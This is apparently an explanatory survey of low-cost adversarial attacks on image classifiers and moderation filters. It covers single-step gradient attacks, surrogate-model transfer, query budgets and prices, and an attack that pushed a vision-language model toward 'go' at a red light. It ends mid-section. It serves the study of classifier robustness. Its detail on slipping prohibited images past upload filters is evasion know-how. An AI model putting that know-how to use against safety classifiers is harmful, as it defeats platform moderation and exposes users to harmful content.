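# Cheap adversarial attacks at scale and what they show about the fragility of deployed AI classifiers

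## What counts as a cheap adversarial attack?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into "spam" and "not spam", or uploaded pictures into "safe" and "unsafe". An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that leads the classifier to a wrong answer. Some attacks take weeks of skilled work or tens of thousands of trial submissions, while others take only a single calculation or the conversion of a colour photograph to grey. Ordinary spammers can use these low-effort attacks, and so can security testers, who can run them on thousands of inputs and report what share got through.

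### An upload filter and its errors

Social platforms receive far more pictures than their staff can review, and Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) add in *Old Tricks, New Models* that manual review is inconsistent and exposes reviewers to harmful material. So a platform passes each picture to a model, often one it rents from a larger company. For example, OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score for each kind of harm.

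The model receives a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue brightness), so a picture 200 pixels square becomes 120,000 numbers. From these the model computes a score for each category, and the scores determine the label. Its developers train it on pictures whose labels they know, and they measure its error with a *loss*, a number that rises as the probability the model gives the correct label falls. The loss changes smoothly, so it registers changes to the picture that are far too small to switch the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

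An attacker exploits that smoothness by measuring how the model's error responds to small changes in the input while the model itself stays fixed. The *gradient* lists how fast the error would rise or fall if each of the 120,000 input values increased slightly. A standard procedure called backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so the attacker doesn't have to test each value separately.

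A small change in a direction chosen to mislead a model can do far more damage than much larger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and about half still got the right label. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed to raise a particular model's error, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

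Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples. The term usually means an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still judge it correctly. Because the early examples looked identical to the originals, many researchers came to treat invisibility as part of the definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that real attackers seldom need it. One of their cases is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, and will accept odd cropping or a film of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field from the same year, likewise describe the demand for minimal changes as the main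 misconception about these attacks. Much of the effort in the elaborate methods goes into finding the smallest possible change, and an attacker who can accept a visible change can skip that work.

### What the attacker can see and do

*Evasion* means altering an input at the time of use so that a classifier misclassifies it, without changing the model or its training data. (Tampering with the training data is called *poisoning*, a separate subject.) In a *white-box* attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and so can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. A *query* is one input the attacker submits to the target system, which may answer with a detailed score or only a label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) defend the white-box assumption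 as a test against the worst case and regard black-box attacks as the most practical.

Researchers use terms like "black-box" loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared definitions across papers from leading security conferences. In one paper, the black-box attacker has no access even to substitute data, while in another the attacker starts with trained models for the same task. An attacker who has such models has much of the work already done, so the label "black-box" does not by itself establish that an attack was cheap.

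The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make to any single input value. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. This measure suits attacks that spread a faint pattern over the picture. It is poorly suited to a colour negative, which can move a value from one end of the scale to the other and still leave the scene recognisable. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs whose verdict the attack changes, counting only inputs that the system first judged correctly or flagged. Alecci and colleagues, for instance, count only pictures that a service flagged as unsafe before the edit, which excludes pictures the filter had already missed.

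### Three ways to be cheap

A *single-step attack* saves computation by computing the gradient only once and making one change. The standard version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), moves every input value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error. An *iterative attack* takes many small steps, computes a fresh gradient at each, and usually brings the result back within the budget if it goes over. Forty steps take about forty times as much computation as one, but they can cause the same error while using less of the budget. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced an iterative attack whose changes were on average about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient method in one comparison, and about ten times smaller on photographs from the ImageNet collection.

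Either way the attacker needs a gradient, and outsiders rarely have one for a deployed model. A *fixed transformation* doesn't need one. It is a ready-made edit, such as removing the colour from a picture, inverting it into a negative or swapping the red and blue channels, and the attacker can apply it without knowing anything about the target or querying it first. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that blind changes of this general sort are the most practical attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, because an intruder can neither see the detector's gradients nor query it. But the edit isn't aimed at the model's weak points, so it may fail. Blur and random noise are nearly as simple but come in different strengths, and an attacker who wants the right strength for a given picture may have to find it by trial, which requires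 queries.

The remaining way to save effort is reuse. The attacker makes an adversarial example against a *surrogate*, a model under the attacker's own control, and submits it to the hidden target. If the example fools the target too, researchers call this *transfer*. Making the example may take a lot of work, and so may building the surrogate, which some methods train on answers collected from the target, but each further use takes little. An attacker can also combine this with other savings, for instance by making the example on the surrogate with a single gradient step.

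Other attacks work through queries alone. The attacker submits slightly different versions of an input and uses the changes in the scores to estimate the gradient, which the system does not reveal. If the system returns only labels, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. According to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), an attack with labels alone generally needs 10,000 to 50,000 queries to force one particular wrong category. Vassilev and colleagues give a much lower figure, typically under 1,000, for recent techniques for evading a classifier. An upload filter is a favourable case for the attacker here, because the only wrong answer they need is "safe". Starting from an adversarial example made on a surrogate model can also shorten the search. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, this reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the test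 images needed no more than 12.

### Computing, queries, money and human time

A description of an attack as "cheap" should specify which resource it saves. The single-step attack was designed to reduce computation. That saving hardly matters for one picture, but it matters for a tester with a million pictures or a developer who wants to attack every training image repeatedly.

The number of queries an attack needs also affects whether it counts as cheap, because providers limit queries and some queries attract attention. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) separates queries that a filter flags from queries that pass, and gives flagged ones more weight. This is sensible because an account that keeps submitting prohibited pictures is likely to lose its access. But minimizing only flagged queries can make the total absurdly large. Earlier "stealthy" attacks could generate around a million unflagged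 queries for every hundred flagged ones.

Queries have been fairly inexpensive for years. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) priced a million queries to a commercial nudity detector at $2,400, or $2.40 per thousand. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that image services usually charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand by then, and puts an attack with 100,000 queries at a little over $100. At those rates, testing one fixed edit on one picture costs a fraction of a cent. OpenAI currently charges nothing for its moderation service under its usage policies.

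Human time is the resource that researchers most often leave out when they compare attacks, and including it can reverse the ranking. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) so that all seven detectors would accept them as legitimate. Four teams succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used about a thirtieth as many queries as the fourth-placed team, but they were two specialists who made their last submission on day 42. The contestant who used 608 queries worked alone and had finished by day 12, and the team with nearly 10,000 had apparently left most of the work to a script. The records give elapsed days rather than hours of labour, and the winners deliberately held back to watch their rivals, so we can't calculate exactly how much work each attack took. But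 the records do show that an attack with few queries can still require a great deal of expertise.

In a public exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the main expense for a criminal business is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark on them, rather than the optimisation behind an adversarial example. An attacker who uses a fixed edit found in every photo editor avoids most of that expense, because the software already exists.

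### From spam filters to a single gradient

The inexpensive attacks came first, and they didn't require gradients. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of evasion to Kearns and Li in 1988, but the practice developed around email. Spammers misspelled words that were typical of spam and added words typical of honest mail. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed why this worked on linear filters. These filters add up a weight for each word, so a few well-chosen changes could get a message past them and leave it readable. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, and when filters started to extract that text, spammers added random noise to the images.

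In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear classifier to detect malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion they could think of succeeded with 0.025% of the files. They attributed this surprising robustness to the model's nonlinearity, and many researchers had hoped that more complex, nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one. That same year, Biggio and several colleagues evaded nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same technique to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

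In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reached nearly the same result while studying a different question, what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected something meaningful in the picture to shift. For a picture x and a chosen wrong label l, they searched for a change r that made c|r| + loss(x + r, l) as small as possible, where the loss term draws the picture toward the wrong label, |r| penalises large changes, and c sets the balance between the two. The method was slow because an optimiser needed many rounds of computation for each value of c, and they had to search over c as well.

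Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a faster attack to help defend models. In *adversarial training*, developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, which requires a constant supply of new ones. The earlier method's "expensive constrained optimization" had made this impractical. Their attack needed only one gradient per example, which made adversarial training feasible. It also let anyone with a copy of a model attack a whole test set and measure the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

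The percentage is harder to interpret, because a cheap attack's success rate depends on the attack and the test conditions as well as on the system in use. Šrndić and Laskov's 0.025% was accurate for the particular attack they measured, but it said very little about how well a better one would do. A high rate can overstate the platform's weakness, because the platform may also check the account and its behaviour, so a picture that changes the classifier's verdict may still not be published.

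## How can one gradient step fool an image classifier?

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value in an image so slightly that any one change has almost no effect on the classifier. But the attacker can use a single gradient to choose the direction of every change, so the effects add up across the image instead of cancelling.

### Small changes to a linear score

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear filter. With n input values, its score is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose that a positive score means "unsafe" and a negative one means "safe", and that an attacker may change each value by at most ε. Where a weight is positive, the attacker lowers the value by ε, and where a weight is negative, the attacker raises it by ε. Every change then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, and together they lower it by

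ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the short proof that no other change within the budget can move a linear score further. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the argument, stressed the role of n. The budget limits each value separately, so it stays the same for a larger picture, while every extra value adds to the total effect.

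A colour picture 224 pixels square has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a single brightness level is ε = 1/255. With m = 0.001, εmn is 150,528 × 0.001 ÷ 255, or about 0.59. This lowers a picture's score from 0.5 to about −0.09, so the filter passes it as safe.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change by coin toss, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. These mostly cancel, and the remaining shift typically grows with √n rather than n. When all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.0015, which is about 388 (√150,528) times smaller than the attack's. To shift the score by 0.5, the noise would need to change each value by about 1.3, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. Uneven weights make noise somewhat more effective, but the gap remains very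 large. This explains why noise did so little damage in Szegedy and colleagues' test.

The result also depends on the assumed value of m. If filters for larger pictures had proportionally smaller weights, εmn wouldn't grow. A large input makes a classifier easier to fool only if the magnitudes of the weights also add up to a large total.

### From a linear score to a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights that connects pixels to the score, so the attack uses the gradient of the loss instead. The general formula is

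x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's parameters and J is the loss. The "sign" keeps only whether each entry of the gradient ∇ₓJ is positive or negative. The sizes aren't needed because the limit ε applies to each value in the picture separately, so changing a less important value by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to another. A variant that limits the overall length of the change keeps the sizes and moves the picture along the gradient itself.

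The formula is exact for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If the label y is +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where b is a constant, and its gradient is −y·p·w, where p is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Since p is always positive, the signs of the gradient depend only on the label and the weights, so computing the gradient again at another point would give the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, and the pattern they added had no visible relation to either digit.

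In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the attack relies on the approximation J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇ₓJ(x), which treats the loss as a straight slope around the original picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the approximation works because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers who use S-shaped units try to keep them mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

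Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues tested the approximation on handwritten digits in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017). For each digit, they predicted the smallest budget that would fool the network if its scores changed linearly. They calculated this budget by dividing the gap between the top score and a rival category's score by the rate at which the attack closes that gap. The predictions were close to the real thresholds for digits that needed only a small change, and became less reliable as the required change grew.

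### The original success figures

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier, which has a single layer of weights, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1.

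These budgets were large. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, and people can still read the digits only because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to rescaled images, where it was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the values, so it doesn't convert directly into brightness levels. The same paper includes a photograph that a larger network misclassified after a change of about one brightness level, but this is a single example.

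Two years later Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested one-step attacks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. Their network, Inception v3, labelled 78.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Under the fast gradient sign method, its accuracy fell to about 31–37% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The attack therefore made the network mislabel at least 53–60% of the photographs it had first labelled correctly.

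Their best-known figures come from a variant that steers the picture toward a chosen wrong category:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target)).

The minus sign appears because the attacker now wants to reduce the loss for the wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues picked the category the network considered least likely, so the attack didn't need the correct label. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% with a budget of 2 levels, to 27.2% with 4 or 8, and to 29.5% with 16. For a filter with two categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", this variant and the standard method produce the same change, because making one answer less probable makes the other more probable.

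Repeated small steps toward the least likely category did far more damage, cutting the network's accuracy to 1.8% at 8 levels and 0.7% at 16. The direction of the steps mattered as well as their number. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the ordinary step, away from the correct label, accuracy at 16 levels was still 25.9%, not much lower than after a single step.

### Why a larger budget stops helping

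With the single-step variant on ImageNet, raising the maximum pixel change, ε, from 2 levels to 16 lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and accuracy rose slightly between 8 and 16. This couldn't happen with a linear model, where the damage would keep growing in proportion to ε.

The attacker computes the gradient at the original image. As the attack changes the image, some ReLU units switch on or off, which alters the gradient. Its sign flips for many input values, and pushing those values further the same way works against the attack. An iterative attack can correct this at its next step, but a single-step attack keeps going in the original direction.

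The straight-line approximation is also least accurate in the direction the attacker takes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that, at a budget of 8/255, it predicted the change in loss much less accurately for changes made by the fast gradient sign method than for random changes of the same size. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that the loss of ordinary networks curves sharply in certain directions, and gives this as the reason twenty steps work so much better than one. The loss hardly curves in most other directions, which *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) offers as an explanation for why random noise has so little effect.

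Sometimes there is also little accuracy left to remove. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tested a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together, on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method changed all 150,528 input values and reduced accuracy from 97.28% to 22.58% at a budget of 8/255. Budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 reduced it to 15.98%, 13.24% and 12.67%. The last figure is little better than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories.

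Cubuk and colleagues found that the error added by the attack grew roughly in proportion to ε up to about 0.2 of a brightness level, where it reached 10–25 percentage points on every ImageNet network they studied. In more than 95% of successful attacks, the second-ranked category was the first to overtake the top one. The network had given these two categories nearly equal scores on the original pictures. An attacker who uploads an ordinary image file couldn't use a change that small, because the file stores whole brightness levels and rounding would erase it. A single-step attack on such a file gains most from its first few levels.

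### Linear slopes or fragile patterns?

The success of an attack that assumes linearity supported Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that deep networks can be fooled because they behave too linearly. Many researchers had suspected the opposite, that the networks are so nonlinear that pockets of error lie close to every picture. A plot for a single handwritten 4 also supported the linear explanation, because the scores changed in visibly straight segments as ε grew and the wrong answer held over a wide range. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near stored reference points. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%. Such models generalise poorly, though, and attempts to build deeper ones that resisted the attack produced networks that couldn't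 fit their training data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer the main rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the category, although people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. A network trained for accuracy learns any pattern that improves it, including these fragile ones as well as ears and tails. An attacker who alters the fragile patterns is therefore changing real evidence about the category.

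Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that would look mislabelled to a person. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, slightly with an iterative attack until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. If the attack had exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong labels were random. It reached 43.7% when each category was always relabelled as one particular other category, so that the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Training on the normal data gave 95.3%.

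The finding held up when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also repeated a control by Preetum Nakkiran, who designed adversarial examples to fool one network while leaving other copies of it unaffected. Networks trained on those examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. So the adversarial changes in the main experiment carried information about the categories, but an attacker can also fool a network without using such information.

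Ilyas and colleagues raise two objections to linearity as a full explanation. Some adversarial examples lie where the straight-line approximation no longer holds, and classifiers that are less linear haven't proved more robust. The work on curvature adds what seems a stronger objection, which is that adversarial training makes a network's loss *more* like a straight slope and yet the network resists attacks better. In the formula εmn, however, a straight slope does no harm if the weights are small enough in total. The linear argument is therefore better read as a claim about how steep the slope is when an attacker changes every value at once, rather than as the original slogan that networks are "too linear".

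Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a single gradient step can also fool untrained networks, which have random weights and have learned no patterns from data. With high probability, one step is enough to reverse the output. For an input with d values, the step needs to be only about 1/√d as long as the input, so it becomes relatively smaller as d grows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the proof to networks with more layers. It also notes that some geometric theories explain why adversarial examples exist everywhere but not why such a simple method finds them.

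Cubuk and colleagues studied the same question using a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels for MNIST digits. The error caused by small changes grew with ε in almost the same way as for networks trained on correct labels. They concluded that networks are vulnerable mainly because so many pictures have nearly tied scores, rather than because of depth or the large number of input pixels. This disagrees with Goodfellow and colleagues less than it appears to, because the smallest ε that fools a network is the gap between the top two scores divided by the rate at which the gap closes as ε grows. Cubuk and colleagues emphasise how often the gap is small, while Goodfellow and colleagues emphasise how the rate builds up over many pixels.

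Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each weakness contributes. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered images also affected four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of the successful adversarial examples hardly affected the other four, which suggests that they exploited quirks of a single network. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2%, so larger changes apparently exploit patterns that all five networks had learned. The attacks used 100 steps on CIFAR-10 images, so the proportions may differ for a single step.

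The disagreement matters in practice because, if fragile patterns in the data were the whole problem, developers could fix it by cleaning the data. Cleaning helps, but so far it is not a substitute for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the patterns used by an attack-resistant network. An ordinary network trained on these pictures kept 21.85% accuracy under an iterative attack that reduced one trained on the originals to zero, but adversarial training achieved 70.9%. Crawford and colleagues used a different kind of attack budget, set at 8/255, and found a wider gap, with 2.0% accuracy for the cleaned data and 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found evidence that the network trained on cleaned data was using fragile patterns again.

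Other researchers dispute the account of the patterns themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are not as real as ordinary visual features, because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store many features in overlapping form, which lets an attacker disturb one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones. Its experiments, on toy models and one small image network, support this overlap as one cause among several.

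On this evidence, the linear argument best explains why one gradient is enough to fool a classifier and why the change to the image can be so small. Fragile patterns explain much of what the gradient picks out in trained networks. They also explain why separately trained networks often share a weakness.

### Single-step attacks on current vision models

Researchers still use the fast gradient sign method as a quick measure of robustness. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) compares it with other measures and applies it to vision-language models as well as classifiers. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. It has no fixed list of categories, so the attack raises the loss on a reference answer, and the test is whether the model's answer still matches that reference.

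Recent results for ordinary classifiers vary widely. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 still in common use, with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. One step reduced accuracy from 81.48% to 17.09%, and ten smaller steps within the same budget reduced it to 2.00%. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), a ResNet-50 with nearly the same starting accuracy was still 52.46% accurate after one step. Two vision transformers in that study, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, did about as well. The table also includes the 2016 figures for the least-likely-category variant and the results for the transformer tested on CIFAR-10.

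| Model | Unaltered | After one step | After many steps | Net loss from one step | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (2016) | 78.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% | 65% | 8/255 for both attacks |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 (2025) | 97.28% | 22.58% | – | 77% | 8/255 |
| ResNet-50 (2026) | 81.48% | 17.09% | 2.00% | 79% | 0.1 for both attacks |
| ResNet-50, compression study (2026) | 80.10% | 52.46% | 9.67% | 35% | One step about 15 times larger |
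| ViT-B/16, compression study (2026) | 80.00% | 46.78% | 5.12% | 42% | One step about 15 times larger |
| ViT-L/16, compression study (2026) | 78.83% | 48.21% | 6.30% | 39% | One step about 15 times larger |

"Net loss" is the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. The attack success rate is at least as high as the net loss, and is higher if the attack also happened to correct some of the model's earlier mistakes.

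In these tests one step still overturned between a third and four fifths of the correct answers. Newer designs don't appear less vulnerable in the table, but the budgets and pictures differ too much between tests to establish a trend. In the compression study, the iterative attack lowered accuracy further, to 5–10%, and changed the pictures far less. Picture quality differed by about 24 decibels between the two attacks. Decibels are logarithmic, so the typical change from the single step was around fifteen times larger.

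Comparisons sometimes give attacks different budgets, and the difference gets little attention. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the single-step attack a budget of 8/255 and one of its main iterative attacks a budget of 0.1, more than three times larger. Any difference between the two results reflects the extra budget as well as the extra steps.

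A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading if the network was inaccurate before the attack. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, attacked five small or older networks, whose accuracy fell by 3 to 84 percentage points. The smallest drop was for a MobileNetV2 that had classified only 18% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. On handwritten digits, the same design started at 96% and lost 8 points, while a simple convolutional network that also started at 96% lost 84. Podder and Ghosh, in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found small networks very easy to fool, with accuracy falling to 10% on MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10 after one step.

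For vision-language models, most of the evidence comes from iterative attacks. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes one on PaliGemma 2, an open model, which was shown a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. "Stop" still had the higher score after four of the twenty steps, but "go" was well ahead by the eighth. Each step was small, so the result doesn't show whether one full-sized step would have worked. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), LLaVA lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy under an iterative attack as the budget grew, while Llama 3.2 Vision lost about 10 and then levelled off.

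All of these tests used models whose gradients the researchers could compute. To use a single-step attack on a commercial moderation service, an outsider would have to compute the gradient on a surrogate model.

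## Do attacks built on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can run a gradient attack on a surrogate model instead, either a free pretrained network or one the attacker trains on similar pictures. Once an altered picture fools the surrogate, the attacker submits it to the hidden classifier a single time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that from a few percent to almost 100% of such pictures also fool the second model, depending on the two models and their data.

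An attacker can use one surrogate model to alter thousands of pictures before sending any to the target, so the provider never sees the run of near-identical trial pictures that query-based attacks produce. But the attacker also learns nothing about the target while making them. A spammer with a thousand interchangeable pictures may not mind if half fail, but a 50% chance is much less useful to someone who needs to get one particular picture through.

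### Why models share weaknesses

The surrogate doesn't have to be a close copy of the target. Let gᵢ be the target's gradient for input value i, and hᵢ the surrogate's. The fast gradient sign method, run on the surrogate, moves each value by ε · sign(hᵢ), so the target's loss rises by roughly

ε Σ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ) = ε(2p − 1) Σ |gᵢ|,

where p is the share of the target's total gradient, by size, on which the two models agree about the sign. If they agree everywhere, the attack works as well as a white-box one. If p is 0.5, the surrogate is no better than a coin toss. In the earlier example of a linear filter, a white-box attack lowered the score by 0.59. A surrogate with p = 0.6 would still lower it by about 0.12, nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise.

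Experiments also suggest that an attack needs to match only part of the target model's gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who recovered the signs of only the largest 20–30% of gradient values fooled classifiers more than 70% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The leading explanation for the agreement, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that this would explain why examples transfer even between different architectures, but it treats the cause as unsettled. It also cites a large 2017 ImageNet study, which found that examples meant to produce any wrong label transferred easily, while those meant to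 produce a chosen wrong label rarely produced that label on another model. This distinction matters less for an upload filter with two categories, because "safe" is the only wrong label it can give a prohibited picture.

### The 2016 finding

Kurakin and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between models in the same 2016 study that tested one-step attacks on ImageNet. They used two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starts, a third version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They used each network in turn to alter 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, and tested the results on the other three.

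| Attack on the surrogate | Transfer rate, counting only examples that fooled the surrogate | Target's error rate on all altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Small steps away from the correct label | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Small steps toward the least likely label | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack that most often fooled the surrogate network it was built on, succeeding more than 99% of the time, was the worst at fooling other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that repeated steps fit the change too closely to the surrogate's parameters, but they didn't investigate further. They concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against a hidden model.

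The first column supports that conclusion more strongly than the second. It shows the results for an attacker who discards any picture that fails on the surrogate, and the single-step attack has a clear lead. If the attacker submits every picture, as in the second column, the ordinary iterative attack comes within a few points of the single-step attack. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of unaltered photographs, so most of the errors in the last row would probably have happened without any attack.

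A larger perturbation budget can also improve transfer even when it barely improves the attack on the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 levels to 16, the number of examples that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. An attacker without full access to the target therefore has a reason to make larger and more visible changes than an attacker with full access would need.

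### Iterative attacks designed for transfer

Single-step attacks later lost their advantage. In 2017 Google Brain ran a contest at the NIPS machine learning conference, with 91 entries in the main attack track and 107 defended classifiers. Each attack program had to alter pictures within a limit of 4 to 16 brightness levels, without querying the classifiers. On 5,000 unpublished pictures, the winning attack succeeded in 78% of trials across the defences, compared with 35% for the organisers' baseline, the single-step fast gradient sign method.

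The winning team, from Tsinghua University, thought that a single step fits the surrogate too loosely, because the straight-line approximation fails over a large change, while ordinary iteration fits it too closely. Their remedy was *momentum*, a running total of the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁.

Each step follows the signs of this total rather than those of the latest gradient alone. Dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops any one step from dominating, and μ sets how much weight earlier steps keep. Directions that recur across steps build up, while those specific to a single point tend to cancel. The team also attacked eight networks at once by averaging their output scores, reasoning that a change that fools all eight is more likely to fool a ninth. The contest score doesn't show how much each idea contributed.

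The winner took 423 seconds per 100 pictures, and the baseline took 17. The fourth-placed entry reached 77% in 76 seconds, so most of the improvement took only four or five times the baseline's computing time. Some defences were also much harder to beat than average. The winning attack succeeded only 14% of the time against the defence that resisted it best, and no attack succeeded more than 34% of the time against its own most resistant defence.

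Later methods look for changes that leave the loss high throughout the surrounding region, so that a slightly different model is likely to make the same mistake. One such attack, from *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), samples 20 nearby points at each of ten steps and computes four gradients for each point, for a total of 800 gradients per picture, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

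The extra computation makes attacks transfer better between similar networks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, 95.2% of the altered pictures fooled Inception v4. In 2016, with the same two designs and budget, the error rate was 45% after one step and 42% after ordinary iteration. The pictures and the trained copies of the networks differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points. The newer attack was much less effective against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which it fooled with 56.7% of the pictures.

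An attacker with a fixed amount of computing time may still prefer the single-step method, because it can process hundreds of pictures in the time the newer method takes for one. If the attacker has only a few pictures and can submit each one once, the newer method is clearly better.

### What breaks transfer

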